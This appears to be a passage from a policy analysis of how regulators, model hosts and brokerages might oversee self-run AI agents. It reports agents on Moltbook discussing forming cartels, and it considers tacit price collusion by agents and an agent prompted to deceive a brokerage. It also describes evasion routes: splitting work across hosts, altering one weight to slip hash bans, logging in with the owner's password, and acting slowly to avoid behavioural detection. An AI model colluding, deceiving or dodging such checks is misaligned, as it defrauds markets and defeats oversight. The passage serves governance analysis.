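### Duties on model hosts

Because so many people rent their models, regulators could reach many small users by placing duties on the few companies that run those models. A regulator could require a host to verify its customers' identities, serve only models whose hashes match an approved list, keep records of calls and investigate signs of misuse. These requirements would restore some of the oversight that the original developer lost when it released the weights.

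A host sees only the part of an agent's work that passes through the model it hosts. If a client's agent asks for a summary of a fund's fact sheet and later places an order, the host may not know that the two are connected. The client could also send the research to one host and the trading decisions to another, so that neither had the whole conversation. Recording more would also reveal more to the host about its customers' private lives, including their finances and messages.

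The client could avoid the host's checks by downloading a smaller model and running it herself. A host in another country might also refuse to follow the rules. The rules would therefore work best against people who need a very large model, want a convenient service and have no strong reason to hide.

Regulators could instead require websites that distribute weights to remove dangerous versions. This would make such models harder to find, but it wouldn't delete copies people already downloaded, and anyone could evade a ban on particular hashes by changing a single weight.

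### Liability for whoever deploys the agent

Another approach is to hold whoever deploys an agent responsible for the harm it causes. This doesn't require an auditor to inspect every installation, and it gives deployers a reason to choose safer models and keep good logs. A business might also pay for an audit to reduce its legal risk or satisfy its insurer.

Otsuka and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that no jurisdiction had established a liability framework for autonomous AI agents. The EU's AI Act, for example, classifies risks but doesn't assign responsibility when an agent exceeds its authority. Owners may still be liable under ordinary law, which applies to what people do with software.

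Competition law shows how far existing rules might extend. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) discusses Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. In February, an agent started a thread there titled "Stop Building Tools. Start Building Cartels", and other agents posted hundreds of comments.

If people use agents to carry out a price-fixing deal they have already made, responsibility is easy to assign. The British competition authority dealt with such a case in 2016, in which two companies selling posters on Amazon used repricing software to avoid undercutting each other. Responsibility is also fairly clear if competitors knowingly hand their pricing decisions to the same system.

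The law is much less clear on tacit collusion, when each company's agent watches and responds to its competitors' prices, or learns by itself that high prices are profitable. Addleshaw Goddard thinks authorities could hold owners responsible for failing to stop their agents from colluding on a forum like Moltbook, though it says this would be a novel step. It sees a credible argument that current rules would not be enough if the agents never communicate directly.

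Competition law applies to businesses, so it would not normally cover the client investing her own savings. Rules against market manipulation can apply to private investors, but an investigator would have to link the trades to her agent and establish what she had told it to do, and she may have deleted the only logs.

Liability also loses much of its force when the owner can't pay. If an agent causes a loss $L$, the owner has assets $A$, and the probability of a successful claim is $p$, the most the owner can expect to pay is roughly

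$$p \times \min(L, A).$$

Suppose the agent causes \$1 million of losses, the claim has a 10% chance of success and the client has \$50,000. Her expected payment is \$5,000, compared with \$100,000 for a company that could pay in full. Compulsory insurance could cover more of the loss, but only if the client tells an insurer about the agent.

### Venues that admit only identified agents

A *venue*, such as a brokerage or marketplace, could require an agent to prove what it is before dealing with it. Nguyen and Husain designed their check of an agent's model, tools and prompt for this purpose. The agent's organisation puts the approved values in a digital credential, and the venue compares them with a signed report that the agent sends with each request. In October 2026, Nguyen and Husain checked several open-source governance tools and found none that let another organisation make this comparison.

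In the simulation, the system refused every request from outsiders without credentials, while agents without the system refused only 20%. Turning on all of the system's protections raised the share of attacks stopped from 43% to 84% across 14 kinds of attack. The remaining 16% still got through, so a venue would need other defences as well.

For a self-run agent, it is hard to decide who may issue the credential. If the client could approve her own agent, as organisations do in this design, she could approve a prompt telling it to deceive the brokerage, and the hashes would still match. The brokerage could instead accept credentials only from an independent body that had examined the exact configuration. But the client would then need a new approval whenever she changed her instructions, which would defeat much of the purpose of a personal assistant.

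The venue also needs a trustworthy measurement from the client's computer, which Nguyen and Husain's simulation didn't provide. Hardware attestation could provide it for some computers, but requiring it would exclude people whose machines don't support it.

An agent can avoid the check even more simply by logging in through the brokerage's ordinary website with the client's own password. The brokerage sees a familiar account and a valid login, so it has no reason to ask for an agent's credential. This is common even in companies. Otsuka and colleagues cite an industry figure that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identity. Others let agents use shared keys or people's credentials.

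The brokerage could try to detect agents by their behaviour, such as how quickly they move between pages. Suppose 1% of 100,000 sessions involve an agent, and the detector flags 90% of those sessions and 2% of the rest. It would flag 900 sessions with an agent and 1,980 without one, so more than two-thirds of the flags would be wrong. An agent could also avoid detection by working more slowly.

A better approach is to give owners a reason to identify their agents. The brokerage could offer a separate connection with its own key, a spending limit and a button that cuts off access at once. Otsuka and colleagues describe this kind of delegated authority, in which an agent receives only some of its owner's powers and can give any agent it calls no more than it has. Many clients would probably prefer such a connection to giving an agent their password.

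Clients who don't use the separate connection would still need some protection. The brokerage could apply the same safeguards to every account, such as a delay on unusually large orders and a confirmation on a separate device. These work whether a person or an agent places the order, as long as the agent can't read the confirmation codes on the client's phone. They limit the damage an order can do, but the brokerage still won't know why someone placed it. If the client's agent buys an unsuitable fund within those limits, the brokerage's log will show an ordinary purchase by the client.
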